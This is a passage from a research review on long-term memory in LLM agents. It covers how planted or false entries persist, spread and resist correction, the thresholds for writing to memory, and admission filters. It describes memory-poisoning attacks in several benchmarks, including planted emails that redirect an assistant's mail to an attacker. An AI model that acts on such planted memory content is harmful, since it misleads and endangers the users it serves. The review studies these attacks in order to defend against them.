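|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
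| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Storing the planted text often had no effect on the agent's behaviour. Graphiti kept the text almost every time, but its search returns facts about how things are related, and these often left the text out. Even when a search returned the text, the agent followed it only about a quarter of the time in four of the systems and 14% of the time with Mem0. The text could have less effect on other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the revised text in every later session, but it affected only 15% of the tasks.

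The influence of planted text also weakened as memory filled up. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory and then mixed tasks from all four kinds of work, planted text affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. Small rates per task can still add up, and in Memora, which had the highest rate, the agent carried out the planted objective at least once in 45% of runs. In sequences without the extra conversations, the effect faded over time in four systems but stayed at about 15% of tasks in Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in the model's context.

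Planted text also spread into new entries. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved entries out of the session record it passes to the memory system, so a new copy appears only if the agent repeats or acts on the planted text, or if the system rewrites an old entry. Even so, among the sessions that retrieved planted content, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one copy written after the first session. With the revised text, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting only the original entry would have left these copies in place.

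### Does a lasting error resist correction?

These results show how long an error lasts when nobody tries to remove it, but an error can last a long time and still be easy to remove. MPBench and MemoryDojo are like a version of the warehouse experiment in which people heard about the paint and gas but never received a correction. Measuring how hard an error is to remove requires correcting it, deleting it or rolling back the memory, and then checking what the agent does next.

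*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction made in conversation. An agent stored a preference for tools marked as risky and used one. The user then said that such tools might be unsafe and asked for the safe ones. On later tasks in the same session, agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all returned to the risky tools in 100% of trials. The correction was still in the conversation, so the models apparently had both statements and followed the older one.

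The stored preference was still in force, and the agents' instructions told them to follow it. The result therefore shows that a correction can fail if it never reaches the store, not that the preference would have survived an edit. In a related test without a correction, Xu and colleagues stored the developer's rules separately and told the agent that these always outrank user preferences. Use of the risky tool fell from nearly 100% to below 9% in three of six settings, but remained between 58% and 100% in the others.

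*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair the memory store itself. The researchers planted a harmful entry in 310 cases, using 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. Where the entry was stored, they gave the agent a general request to repair its memory, without identifying the bad entry. The agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of these cases, but they both did this and kept every legitimate entry they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. They lost legitimate entries more often than they failed to deal with the planted one.

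With A-MEM as the memory system, the full repair succeeded in 88% to 93% of cases when the agent program was OpenClaw, but only 21% to 49% when it was HERMES. Chen, Xie and colleagues judged success by inspecting the memory store and did not give the repaired agents another task, so a wrong conclusion that the judge missed could still affect later work.

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) deleted the planted entries and ran the search again, and more than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean. That suggests the errors depended on the entries still being in the store. But each case consists of a background history, the planted entries and a question that depends on them, so the agent has little chance to draw further conclusions, whereas the purchasing assistant had months to do so.

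Gao and colleagues also describe a way to find the entries responsible for an answer. They remove entry i from the search results, ask the question again and measure how much the answer changes, Δᵢ. For two entries, they compare the separate effects with the effect of removing both, Δᵢⱼ:

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose a change in the answer counts as 1 and no change as 0. If a false answer needs both entries, removing either one or both changes it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the two entries are copies of the same error, removing one changes nothing because the other remains, but removing both changes the answer, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Someone who tested entries one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither copy contributed to the answer. After an error has spread, anyone looking for its cause therefore has to remove related entries together.

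Rollback restores an earlier state of the store. In a test reported in *memorywire* (2026), a paper that proposes a common format for memory operations, the researchers planted 30 entries and scored each recovery method as

recovery = [2EU / (E + U)] × R

The score combines E, how completely a method removes the planted entries, U, how much useful memory it keeps, and R, how well it prevents the entries from coming back. Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because U is zero. A method that removed every planted entry for good but lost half the useful memory would score 0.67. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored only 0.036 because the planted claims sounded plausible. Using records of each entry's origin was the most effective way to recover. The researchers also built the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

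None of these repair tests compares a repaired agent with one that never received the claim. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes After-DeleteBench, a benchmark that checks whether deleted information returns in a later session and compares the result with agents that never saw that information. The benchmark uses synthetic strings and material derived from them, so it is closer to testing whether secrets were deleted than whether beliefs were corrected.

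Two papers cite reports of real incidents, but neither describes how anyone cleaned up the affected memories. Dash and colleagues cite cases involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security team on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the manipulation of AI memory for profit.

### When the error is also on the web

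Cleaning one agent's memory may not help if the false claim is also in a source that the agent consults. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from earlier that year in which paid services published many promotional articles online for a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants recommended it as a top choice.

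Their October study reproduced the problem with groups of six agents. One agent, the fabricator, promoted a false claim, and the other five had to judge it. All six could exchange messages, keep private notes and search a simulated web. The fabricator published an article in every round, and any other agent that accepted the claim published one too. The study used 540 invented claims and ten models. The models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims when asked about them directly. After ten rounds, acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and on which agents could message one another. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35% and GPT-5.5 averaged 50%.

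In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent at first treated an invented Amazon project as uncertain because only one article mentioned it. A round later, it found a second article, called the two sources "independent" and accepted the claim, although both traced back to the fabricator.

But copying by the other agents wasn't the main cause. Acceptance by Qwen3-8B agents was 83.1% when only the fabricator could publish, compared with 84.4% normally. Private memory also mattered little. Acceptance was 85.0% with web search alone, 27.5% with messages alone and 6.6% with memory alone. In this set-up, clearing every agent's private notes would probably have changed very little.

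Yu and colleagues also removed the fabricator after several rounds and let the others continue. Acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, for both models tested. This shows that the belief can persist after the fabricator is removed, although the articles and memories were still there and nobody had disputed them.

### Acting before or after a false belief spreads

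The same study compared two precautions in place from the start with two corrections introduced after the fabricator had left. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | When it began | Agents that accepted the claim | Claims accepted by all five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess sources | Start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on genuine web pages | Start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
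| One article refuting the claim | After round 5 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim was false | After round 5 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

These results don't show that correcting a false belief works better than preventing it, because the precautions were general while both corrections named the false claim. A fair comparison would require sending the same notice before the fabricator began. The results do show that delivery matters. The notice reached every agent directly, whereas the refuting article had to compete in search with up to 30 articles supporting the claim.

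These figures also give a rough estimate of residual influence. Qwen3-8B accepted 4.1% of the claims when asked directly, a rate that can serve as a baseline for agents that never heard them. On that basis, about 0.30 of the claim's effect remained after the notice, calculated as (27.8 − 4.1) / (84.4 − 4.1), and about 0.66 remained after the article. A better baseline would be a group of agents that discussed the topic without a fabricator. The estimate also relies on a direct question about whether the claim was true, so it could miss any influence on later reasoning.

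Yu and colleagues tested whether a planted claim affected later reasoning, but only when it had not been corrected. They asked agents for three recommendations on a topic related to the claim, such as members of a band to follow. Qwen3-8B included the invented item 63% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 included it 15% of the time. Also asking for recommendations after the correction notice would show whether agents that reject the claim still recommend the item.

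### When a model's own articles become its sources

Errors can also spread when nobody plants them. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles from conflicting accounts of 12 facts. From the third round, one group received its own previous articles as part of its source material, while the other received outside material of the same length. By the fifth round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the first group and 85 of 96 in the second. But fewer articles in the first group explicitly endorsed the claim, 14 compared with 22 in the second.

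Reusing their own articles thus made the models less likely to assert the error but slightly more likely to repeat it, often as something others said. The increase is weak evidence of a general pattern, because six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. The distinction still matters for memory, because an entry such as "Some reports say Arden failed its audit" is more cautious than the original but gives the next reader the same false detail.

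Liu then removed only that detail from earlier articles. In the main set of 12 facts, this made almost no difference. The false claim appeared without being rejected in 35 of 48 articles when the detail stayed and 36 of 48 when it was removed, and a repeat gave 36 in both conditions. One edited article no longer named Houston as the site of a NASA briefing that took place in Washington, yet the next article named Houston again. The models were still receiving outside accounts with the false location, which outnumbered the accurate ones three to one.

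## How sure should an agent be before it writes?

An agent should store a claim when the expected gain if it is true outweighs the expected harm if it is false. That harm can continue after the claim is corrected, because the original entry can still affect answers and may already have produced other entries. The simple model below includes both effects and gives a write threshold, the probability of truth above which a claim is worth storing. Its values are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for a working agent.

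### A simple model

Suppose the purchasing assistant is deciding whether to store "Arden failed its safety audit". The model uses these quantities:

- p is the probability that the claim is true.
- U is the number of times the assistant expects to use the entry.
- B is the gain per use if the claim is true, compared with not having the entry.
- L is the net loss per use if the claim is false, on the same comparison.
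- D is the number of uses before a correction arrives.
- r is the residual influence, the share of a false claim's effect that survives the correction.
- m is the number of further false entries that a false entry produces, each used as often as the original.

If the claim is true, storing it gains BU in total. If it is false, the assistant loses L on each of the D uses before the correction and rL on each of the remaining U − D. The further false entries multiply this loss by 1 + m, so the expected harm of a false entry is

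H = L(D + r(U − D))(1 + m)

Storing the claim gains BU with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. It pays when pBU is greater than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

p > H / (H + BU)

Let B = 1, L = 3, U = 20 and D = 5, so a true entry is worth 20. If the correction removes half of the false claim's influence and there are no further false entries, H is 3 × (5 + 0.5 × 15) = 37.5 and the threshold is 37.5 / 57.5, or about 0.65.

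| Situation | r | m | B | H | Write threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correction removes all influence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 0.43 |
| The correction removes half | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 37.5 | 0.65 |
| The correction has no effect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 0.75 |
| It removes half, and the entry has produced another false one | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 75 | 0.79 |
| It removes half, and the assistant could look the claim up instead | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.90 |

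In the last row, the assistant can look the claim up again with a penalty of 0.2 per use, so storing it saves only 0.2 each time. If the lookup would also show that Arden had passed, the assistant also misses the right answer because of a false entry, which adds 0.8 to L and raises the threshold to 0.92.

Faster corrections help only a little when r = 0.5. Even a correction that arrives before the first use lowers the threshold only from 0.65 to 0.60. If corrections removed all influence, a correction that early would lower the threshold to zero, because a false entry would do no harm.

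### The same rule for classifiers

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories, should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a version in which the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for declining. If the likeliest answer has probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when p is above 1 − c, which is 0.8 if c is 0.2.

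The write threshold is Chow's rule in different units. Measure each outcome by how far it falls short of BU, the best possible result. Storing a true claim then costs 0, storing nothing costs BU, and storing a false claim costs H + BU. Dividing by H + BU gives costs of 0, c and 1, where

c = BU / (H + BU)

and 1 − c is the write threshold. In the Arden example with r = 0.5 and m = 0, c is about 0.35.

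Chow's classifier can answer yes, answer no or decline, and it never needs to decline if c is above 0.5. The first row of the table has c = 0.57, so an assistant following the formula would store a claim that is more likely false than true. It would usually do better to store the opposite claim or record its uncertainty, but the simple model considers only one claim at a time. One error may also be more harmful than the other. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that each answer then needs its own threshold. Wrongly recording that Arden passed could bring in unsafe packaging, while wrongly recording that it failed loses a good supplier.

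### What published write rules leave out

Many write rules have a threshold, but it often isn't based on how likely the item is to be true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes storing an item when its importance exceeds a cut-off. Importance can mean how surprising the item is, how large a reward came with it, or how the model rates it from 1 to 10. The false claim about Arden would probably score high on all three.

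*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) comes closer to weighing gain against harm. It defines the reward for writing a fact as the accuracy of later answers with the fact stored, minus the accuracy without it, minus a storage penalty. Storing a false fact that makes later answers wrong therefore gets a negative reward. But a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so the reward doesn't count the extra harm a confident error can do.

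*Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each write as one decision in a long sequence and estimates both its long-run value and the uncertainty of that estimate. This framework could in principle cover everything in the simple model, but the paper gives no numerical threshold.

In the closest published analysis, *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) treat a memory write as a prediction that the system may decline to make. They choose the confidence cut-off that gives the highest share of supported claims while keeping at least 80% of the candidates. This 80% floor takes the place of the penalties for errors and abstentions in Chow's rule, so someone still has to decide whether 80% is right.

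### Does the agent know how likely a claim is to be true?

To apply Chow's rule, an agent only has to know which side of the threshold a claim's probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore too strict in treating the rule as optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

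Larger errors do matter. Suppose the assistant gives each claim in a set a probability of 0.8, but only 60% of them are true. At a threshold of 0.65, it stores them all, expecting to gain an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 37.5 = 8.5 per claim, but it loses an average of 3.

Language models' support scores can be far off, and a score that drops when the model confirms more true details is not a probability. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) had models judge whether a conversation supported a proposed entry, then asked them to check four more details that were already known to be true. The entry and the evidence stayed the same, but the share of valid entries that passed fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with a Gemma model and from 97.4% to 35.5% with a Llama model. It barely changed with Qwen.

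Confident wording is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. When Singh (2026) estimated reliability from a claim's language in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, a confidently phrased falsehood scored 0.96. Memory systems can also make a claim sound more certain than it did in the source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which a memory system turned the remark that someone was "reportedly" an administrator into a plain statement that they were. The hedge disappeared in at least four cases out of five with each of the four models used for extraction. An agent should therefore estimate p from the original source, before it condenses the claim.

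Even a perfect support score covers only part of p, because a source can be wrong. If the assistant is 95% sure it has read the digest correctly and 90% sure the digest is right, p is about 0.86.

### When repetition looks like evidence

An agent may also count the same evidence twice. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, store a probability with each conclusion and raise it when a new observation supports the conclusion:

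new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

Here Δ is the strength of the new evidence, between 0 and 1, and p can't rise above 0.99. The formula suits independent observations. Suppose the assistant starts at 0.6 and treats each monthly review that repeats the advice about Arden as new evidence with Δ = 0.3. After one review p is 0.72, and after two it is 0.80, which is above the 0.79 threshold in the table even though the assistant has learned nothing new.

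Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, point out that agents can also agree because they share a prompt, a tool or an outdated note. Detecting copies would prevent the same source from being counted twice, but it can't show that the source is right.

### How much is a stored entry worth?

The assistant can't know in advance how often it will use an entry, but it doesn't need to, because the threshold depends on D/U, the proportion of uses that come before the correction. If U and D were both ten times larger, the threshold would still be 0.65.

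The gain per use matters more, and it may be small. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with a simple search of the raw conversation history, using three models and three sets of questions. In 90 of the 99 comparisons, the memory system scored lower than a two-round search. Each system still answered some questions that the simple search missed, and some of the tests suit direct search especially well. But if an agent keeps its raw log and can search it easily, B may be close to zero for many extracted facts. At B = 0 the threshold is 1, so no claim would be worth storing separately.

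The simple model also omits some drawbacks of writing. *MMLA* (2026) notes that a write can push out a useful entry or use up resources without improving any later decision. With a penalty of s for this, the threshold becomes (H + s) / (H + BU), and s = 1 raises it from 0.65 to 0.67. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) found that, across four existing memory systems, writing more tended to raise the risk without reliably making the memory more useful.

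Many false entries do no damage. *MemGuard* (2026) traced 22 false entries that had entered active memory. The agent later retrieved 18 of them, 12 influenced an action, and 6 were associated with a failed task. L should therefore be an average over all uses, including those where the entry makes no difference.

The factor 1 + m has a different weakness, because true entries also lead to further entries. If these are just as numerous and useful, the factor applies to both BU and H and cancels out, so only the extra entries that a false claim produces should count towards m. In a store close to capture, m may also keep growing.

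### Checking before writing

An agent usually has more options than storing a claim or dropping it. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, list four: store it, use it only for the current task, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. The agent can check a source to find out whether Arden passed its audit, but only the user can tell it whether an instruction was meant to last.

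The simple model shows when a check is worthwhile. Suppose a check costs k and always reveals the truth. The assistant then stores the claim only if it is true, which is worth pBU − k on average. This is better than both storing the claim unchecked and dropping it when

k / (BU) < p < 1 − k / H

With H = 37.5 and k = 2, the assistant should check whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.95. Asking a colleague whether Arden or Alder failed would probably be this easy. At k = 10 the range narrows to between 0.50 and 0.73, and when k is above about 13, checking is never worthwhile. The 0.65 threshold is therefore mainly for claims that the agent can't check easily.

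Current agents may not use these options well. Li, Yao and Zheng gave four models 70 test cases. When the models had to name the right action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 81.4% of cases and a small Gemma model in 62.9%. When they had to call a tool to carry it out, Claude's accuracy fell to 52.9% and Gemma's to 15.7%. Gemma called the memory-writing tool 41 times and never asked the user. The two versions of the test were also worded differently, so the tool format may not be the only reason for the drop. The correct answers were based on the assumption that a wrong write does more harm than an unnecessary question, which the test didn't measure.

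An agent can also store its uncertainty. Liao and colleagues' system can keep "the service has failed" and "the service is temporarily limiting requests" side by side, each with a probability, so the agent has a reason to try the service again. This helps only if the model reading the entry pays attention to the uncertainty. In the tests in *Manufactured Confidence*, GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model granted access based on hedged entries, ignoring the hedge in every case. Claude Sonnet mentioned the problem in 18 of 19 cases but still granted access.

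### Why one threshold doesn't suit every entry

Wrong claims differ in how much harm they do and how soon someone notices them. The table fixes B = 1, U = 20 and m = 0 and varies the other parameters.

| Claim | L | D | r | Write threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager writes dates as DD/MM/YYYY | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Arden delivers on time | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Arden failed its safety audit | 3 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
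| Arden passed its safety audit | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

The manager will notice a wrong date format at once, and late deliveries will soon expose a false claim that Arden is punctual. A false claim that Arden failed its audit can last much longer, because the assistant stops ordering from Arden. A false claim that Arden passed is the most harmful, so it needs the strongest evidence. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this kind of variation by letting the penalty for declining to predict differ from case to case.

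A single confidence cut-off can fail even when mistakes would be equally harmful for every claim, because different kinds of claim can have the same score but different chances of being right. Owolabi and colleagues examined 4,715 claims that a memory system at Meta had extracted about 100 invented people. The source supported 77.9% of the claims about values and beliefs, compared with 96.2% of the others. Someone who often goes running probably enjoys it, but that doesn't show that they value self-discipline.

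They then compared one cut-off for all claims with a cut-off that applied only to values and beliefs.

| Rule | Claims stored | Stored claims with support | Source facts covered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 100% | 92.2% | 85.3% |
| One cut-off for all claims | 81.8% | 93.8% | 70.3% |
| Cut-off for values and beliefs only | 80.3% | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The two cut-offs discarded about the same number of claims, but the general one reduced coverage by 15 points and the targeted one by only two. How many claims counted as supported depended on which language model judged them. On one sample of claims about values, Gemini 2.5 Pro found support for 84.0% and GPT-5 for 62.4%. Both found less support for these claims than for the rest, so the evidence for using separate cut-offs is stronger than the evidence for setting them at any particular number.

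The threshold might also need to change as the store grows. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an optional schedule that raises the threshold from 0.4 when the store is empty to 0.8 when it is full. Chen and colleagues' copying experiments give some reason to do the opposite and be strictest with an agent's first entries on a topic, because the first few records often determined whether false ones took over.

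### What too strict a threshold costs

In the example with a threshold of 0.65, if the assistant refuses to store a claim that has a 0.8 chance of being true, it gives up an expected gain of 8.5. Nobody is likely to notice, because a missing entry doesn't cause an obvious error that someone could trace back to it.

When a question depends on a stored fact, a missing entry can cause as many failures as a false one. Liu and Zhao gave three models a correct entry, a distorted one or none. Compared with the correct entry, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and having no entry raised it by 93 to 99.5. If a missing answer were as bad as a wrong one, L would be about zero on such questions and the agent should store almost everything. A high threshold makes sense only if wrong answers do more damage than missing ones, or if false entries lead the agent to wrong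 answers on questions it would otherwise have got right.

An agent that writes nothing to memory avoids the errors but also loses the benefits. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), switching off an assistant's memory ended the misleading answers but cut its accuracy on personalised questions to 1%.

A strict test can also reject many true claims. Zhang and Li had a language model score how well the available context supported each claim, and stored only claims that scored at least 0.7. The test rejected none of the true claims in short artificial texts and 7% in one set of real conversations. In another set, where the evidence was often implicit or spread over many messages, it rejected 42% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. With H = 37.5 and BU = 20, rejecting claims at those rates helps overall only if more than about 24% of the candidates are false. About 8% of claims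 were unsupported in the data that Owolabi and colleagues used, and 20% in Liu and Zhao's, so in either case the test would probably do more harm than good.

Requiring several independent sources also keeps out true claims, because many of them have only one source. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), such a rule admitted 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones.

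An assistant loses much less by being strict if it keeps the raw log. If it can look up a refused claim there at a penalty of 0.2 per use, the total penalty for refusing a true claim is 4 instead of 20. The log also lets the assistant reconsider the claim when more evidence arrives.

Strictness does the most harm when the new claim is a correction. In the simple model, storing nothing does no harm, but refusing the colleague's message would leave the false audit entry in use. With 15 uses left, that entry would do another 45 units of harm, and a correction that halves its influence would prevent 22.5. Adding this to the gain from a true claim, with the other values unchanged, lowers the threshold for the correction from 0.65 to 0.47. A test that looks for support in the existing store could instead make the correction harder to accept, because "Arden passed its safety audit" contradicts everything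 the assistant has written about Arden.

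## Which rules for admitting and storing claims have been tested?

An admission rule is a test that a claim must pass before an agent stores it. Researchers have tested rules that check whether a task succeeded, whether a claim agrees with existing entries, how useful it looks and where it came from. Checking results against the right answer worked well, but an agent in real use seldom has it. Requiring agreement with existing entries failed when most of them were false, because the rule rejected true claims. Other designs admit more claims and keep rival conclusions or the original evidence, so that the agent can still discover a mistake later.

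### Storing only successful work

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) was an early comparison of admission rules. It tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, another predicted a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. Each memory entry was a complete record of a task, and the agent used the records of the most similar past tasks as examples.

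All the rules started from the same small set of examples. One added nothing, one added every new record, and one added a record if a language model approved the result. The strictest compared each result with the right answer, as a substitute for review by a careful human. The table shows success rates, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
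|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Add if a model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Add if the result is right | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

On health records and driving, adding every result to memory was worse than adding none. Adding only results the model approved helped greatly on health records, although the model's approval was a poor guide to whether a result was right. Under that rule, the agent answered about 750 of 2,392 questions correctly but stored 1,781 new records, so at least 58% of the stored records were wrong. On driving, the same kind of check did worse than adding nothing.

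Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call "experience-following". This alone doesn't show that the agents copied errors, because similar tasks often have similar answers. A second test gives stronger evidence that they did. The driving agent performed better straight away when its examples contained the correct paths instead of its own past outputs. Under the two looser rules, the gap widened as the agent completed more tasks.

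The researchers also tested deleting records. Removing records the agent seldom retrieved shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and changed success rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. Removing records that had led to poor results raised success by up to 4.3 points when the researchers judged those results against the right answers. When a language model judged the results instead, the network agent's success fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

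Neither kind of deletion would have removed "Avoid Arden", because the purchasing assistant uses that entry often and its orders with other firms go well.

Later studies, some with much stronger models, have shown that checking new records isn't enough, because an agent may start with a store whose records are already mostly false, or write bad summaries of good records.

### Can verified records or agreement stop capture?

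Chen and colleagues tested several remedies in their capture experiments, in which an agent answers from eight randomly chosen records and stores each answer. The store began with nine false records out of ten. In one set of runs, verified true records replaced some of the agent's 150 answers, either at the start, at even intervals or at the end. The table shows the share of these runs that ended in capture. Without verified records, the share was 47%.

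| Verified records | At the start | Spread evenly | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so one run changes it by about seven percentage points. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because when Chen and colleagues repeated the untreated condition on a larger scale, far more than 47% of runs ended in capture. But the three schedules ranked in the same order when each was tested with 220 runs.

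Early records help more because they make up a larger part of the store. Adding one true record to a store that is 90% false lowers the false share to 82% if the store holds ten records, but only to 89.4% if it holds 150. An early record can also influence more of the answers that the agent later stores.

Another rule admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority of those already stored. When most of the starting records were true, the rule helped or made no difference for each of the five models. When nine out of ten were false, every model ended with about 99.3% of its records false, including models that had sometimes recovered without the rule.

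The majority is weak evidence because the agent wrote its later records after reading the earlier ones, as the purchasing assistant did in its repeated monthly reviews. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and each of five reports has a 70% chance of being right. If the reports are independent and all five agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If four are copies of the first, the odds are only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1.

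Chen and colleagues also labeled each record with its origin. The labels changed the outcome only when they helped indicate which records were true. Knowing that the agent wrote a record doesn't help much if its own answers are as likely to be right as the records it read. Even when the labels were informative, a closer match between origin and truth didn't steadily increase the effect in any of the five models. Origin labels are still useful for repair.

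### Scoring how useful an entry will be

Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result for the majority rule applies to systems that weigh several factors. One such system is A-MAC, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*. It gives each candidate entry a score:

S = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

Each factor runs from 0 to 1:

- U is a language model's estimate of how useful the entry will be.
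- C measures how closely its wording matches something in the conversation.
- N is one minus its similarity to the closest existing entry, so new information scores higher.
- R measures how recent it is, and halves about every 69 hours.
- T depends on the type of information, with stable facts such as preferences scoring higher than passing moods.

The weights add up to 1, and A-MAC stores the entry if S reaches a threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights and threshold that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of stored entries that were worth storing) and recall (the share of worthwhile entries that the system stored). Unlike the write threshold in the previous section, this threshold therefore doesn't account for how much harm a false entry does.

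On conversations from LoCoMo, a test of long-term memory, A-MAC had a precision of 41.7% and a recall of 97.2%, compared with 37.1% and 100% for an existing system, A-MEM. These percentages correspond to 35 worthwhile entries out of 84 stored by A-MAC and 36 out of 97 stored by A-MEM, so A-MAC kept out 12 more unneeded entries but lost one useful one. The published F1 scores are inconsistent. A combined F1 score has to lie between those of its parts, but the overall score of 0.583 is higher than the scores for both personal conversations (0.482) and professional ones (0.338).

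The test mainly measured whether entries would be useful, so it provides little evidence about whether A-MAC keeps out false ones. Removing the type factor lowered F1 to 0.476, while removing C, which checks whether the conversation supports an entry, lowered it only to 0.568.

That check compares wording, so it is poorly suited to catching when one name is mistaken for another. "Arden failed its safety audit" would score 0.8 against "Alder failed its safety audit" because four of its five words match in the same order.

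A-MAC may also make corrections harder to store. It treats two entries as conflicting when their content differs but their similarity is above 0.85, so a correction it recognises as a conflict scores less than 0.15 for novelty. If the correction still scores higher overall than the old entry, A-MAC replaces the old entry with a merged version. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the false claim survives the merge.

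### Filtering emails and calendar invitations

A rule designed to select useful entries can let in planted ones. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent office assistants emails and calendar invitations containing false claims or harmful requests. One email said that a colleague's address had changed, so that the assistant would later write to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted content, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. When A-MAC was used to filter what was stored, it still admitted 84% of the planted entries phrased as plausible facts or polite requests.

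Torres and colleagues then built AM-Sentry, which has three levels of strictness. The lowest asks a language model only whether an entry will be useful. The middle level has the model score the entry's usefulness (u), its reliability (r), how identifiable its source is (o) and how much its type could direct the agent's behaviour (t). It stores the entry if both of these conditions hold:

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4

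t(1 − o) < 0.6

The second condition stops instructions from untrusted senders but not false facts. An instruction has t = 1 and an untrusted email has o = 0.2, so the product is 0.8 and the rule rejects the instruction. A plain fact has t = 0, so it passes the second condition whoever sent it. If the model also rates it as essential, with u = 1, it passes the first condition even with zero reliability. "Arden failed its safety audit" could get in this way, and so could the colleague's new address, because contact information has a t of only 0.1. This may partly explain why the middle level still admitted at least 70% of the planted entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

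AM-Sentry's strictest level scores each entry on seven points, including the possible harm, the source and any contradiction with existing entries. A second model then looks for signs that the planted text manipulated the first. This cut the average admission rate to 15% with three of the models, but the small Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%. AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the agent retrieves them. With the strictest level and this screen together, planted content changed the assistants' behaviour less than 12% of the time with the three stronger models and 20% of the time with Llama.

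Most of the protection reduced the accuracy of the assistants' answers only slightly. Torres and colleagues tested the assistants on a simulated working week that included changes such as extended deadlines. For A-MEM, the strictest level or the retrieval screen typically lowered the match between its answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores fell further with Llama because it blocked many legitimate entries, even at the lowest level.

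The strictest level could still keep out an important correction. Its instructions call for a low score for anything that could change the agent's behaviour or that contradicts several existing entries. The colleague's message about Arden meets both conditions. The assistants could still handle the simulated week, which suggests that the models didn't apply these instructions too literally. But the correction about Arden contradicts months of entries, not just one as a new deadline usually does.

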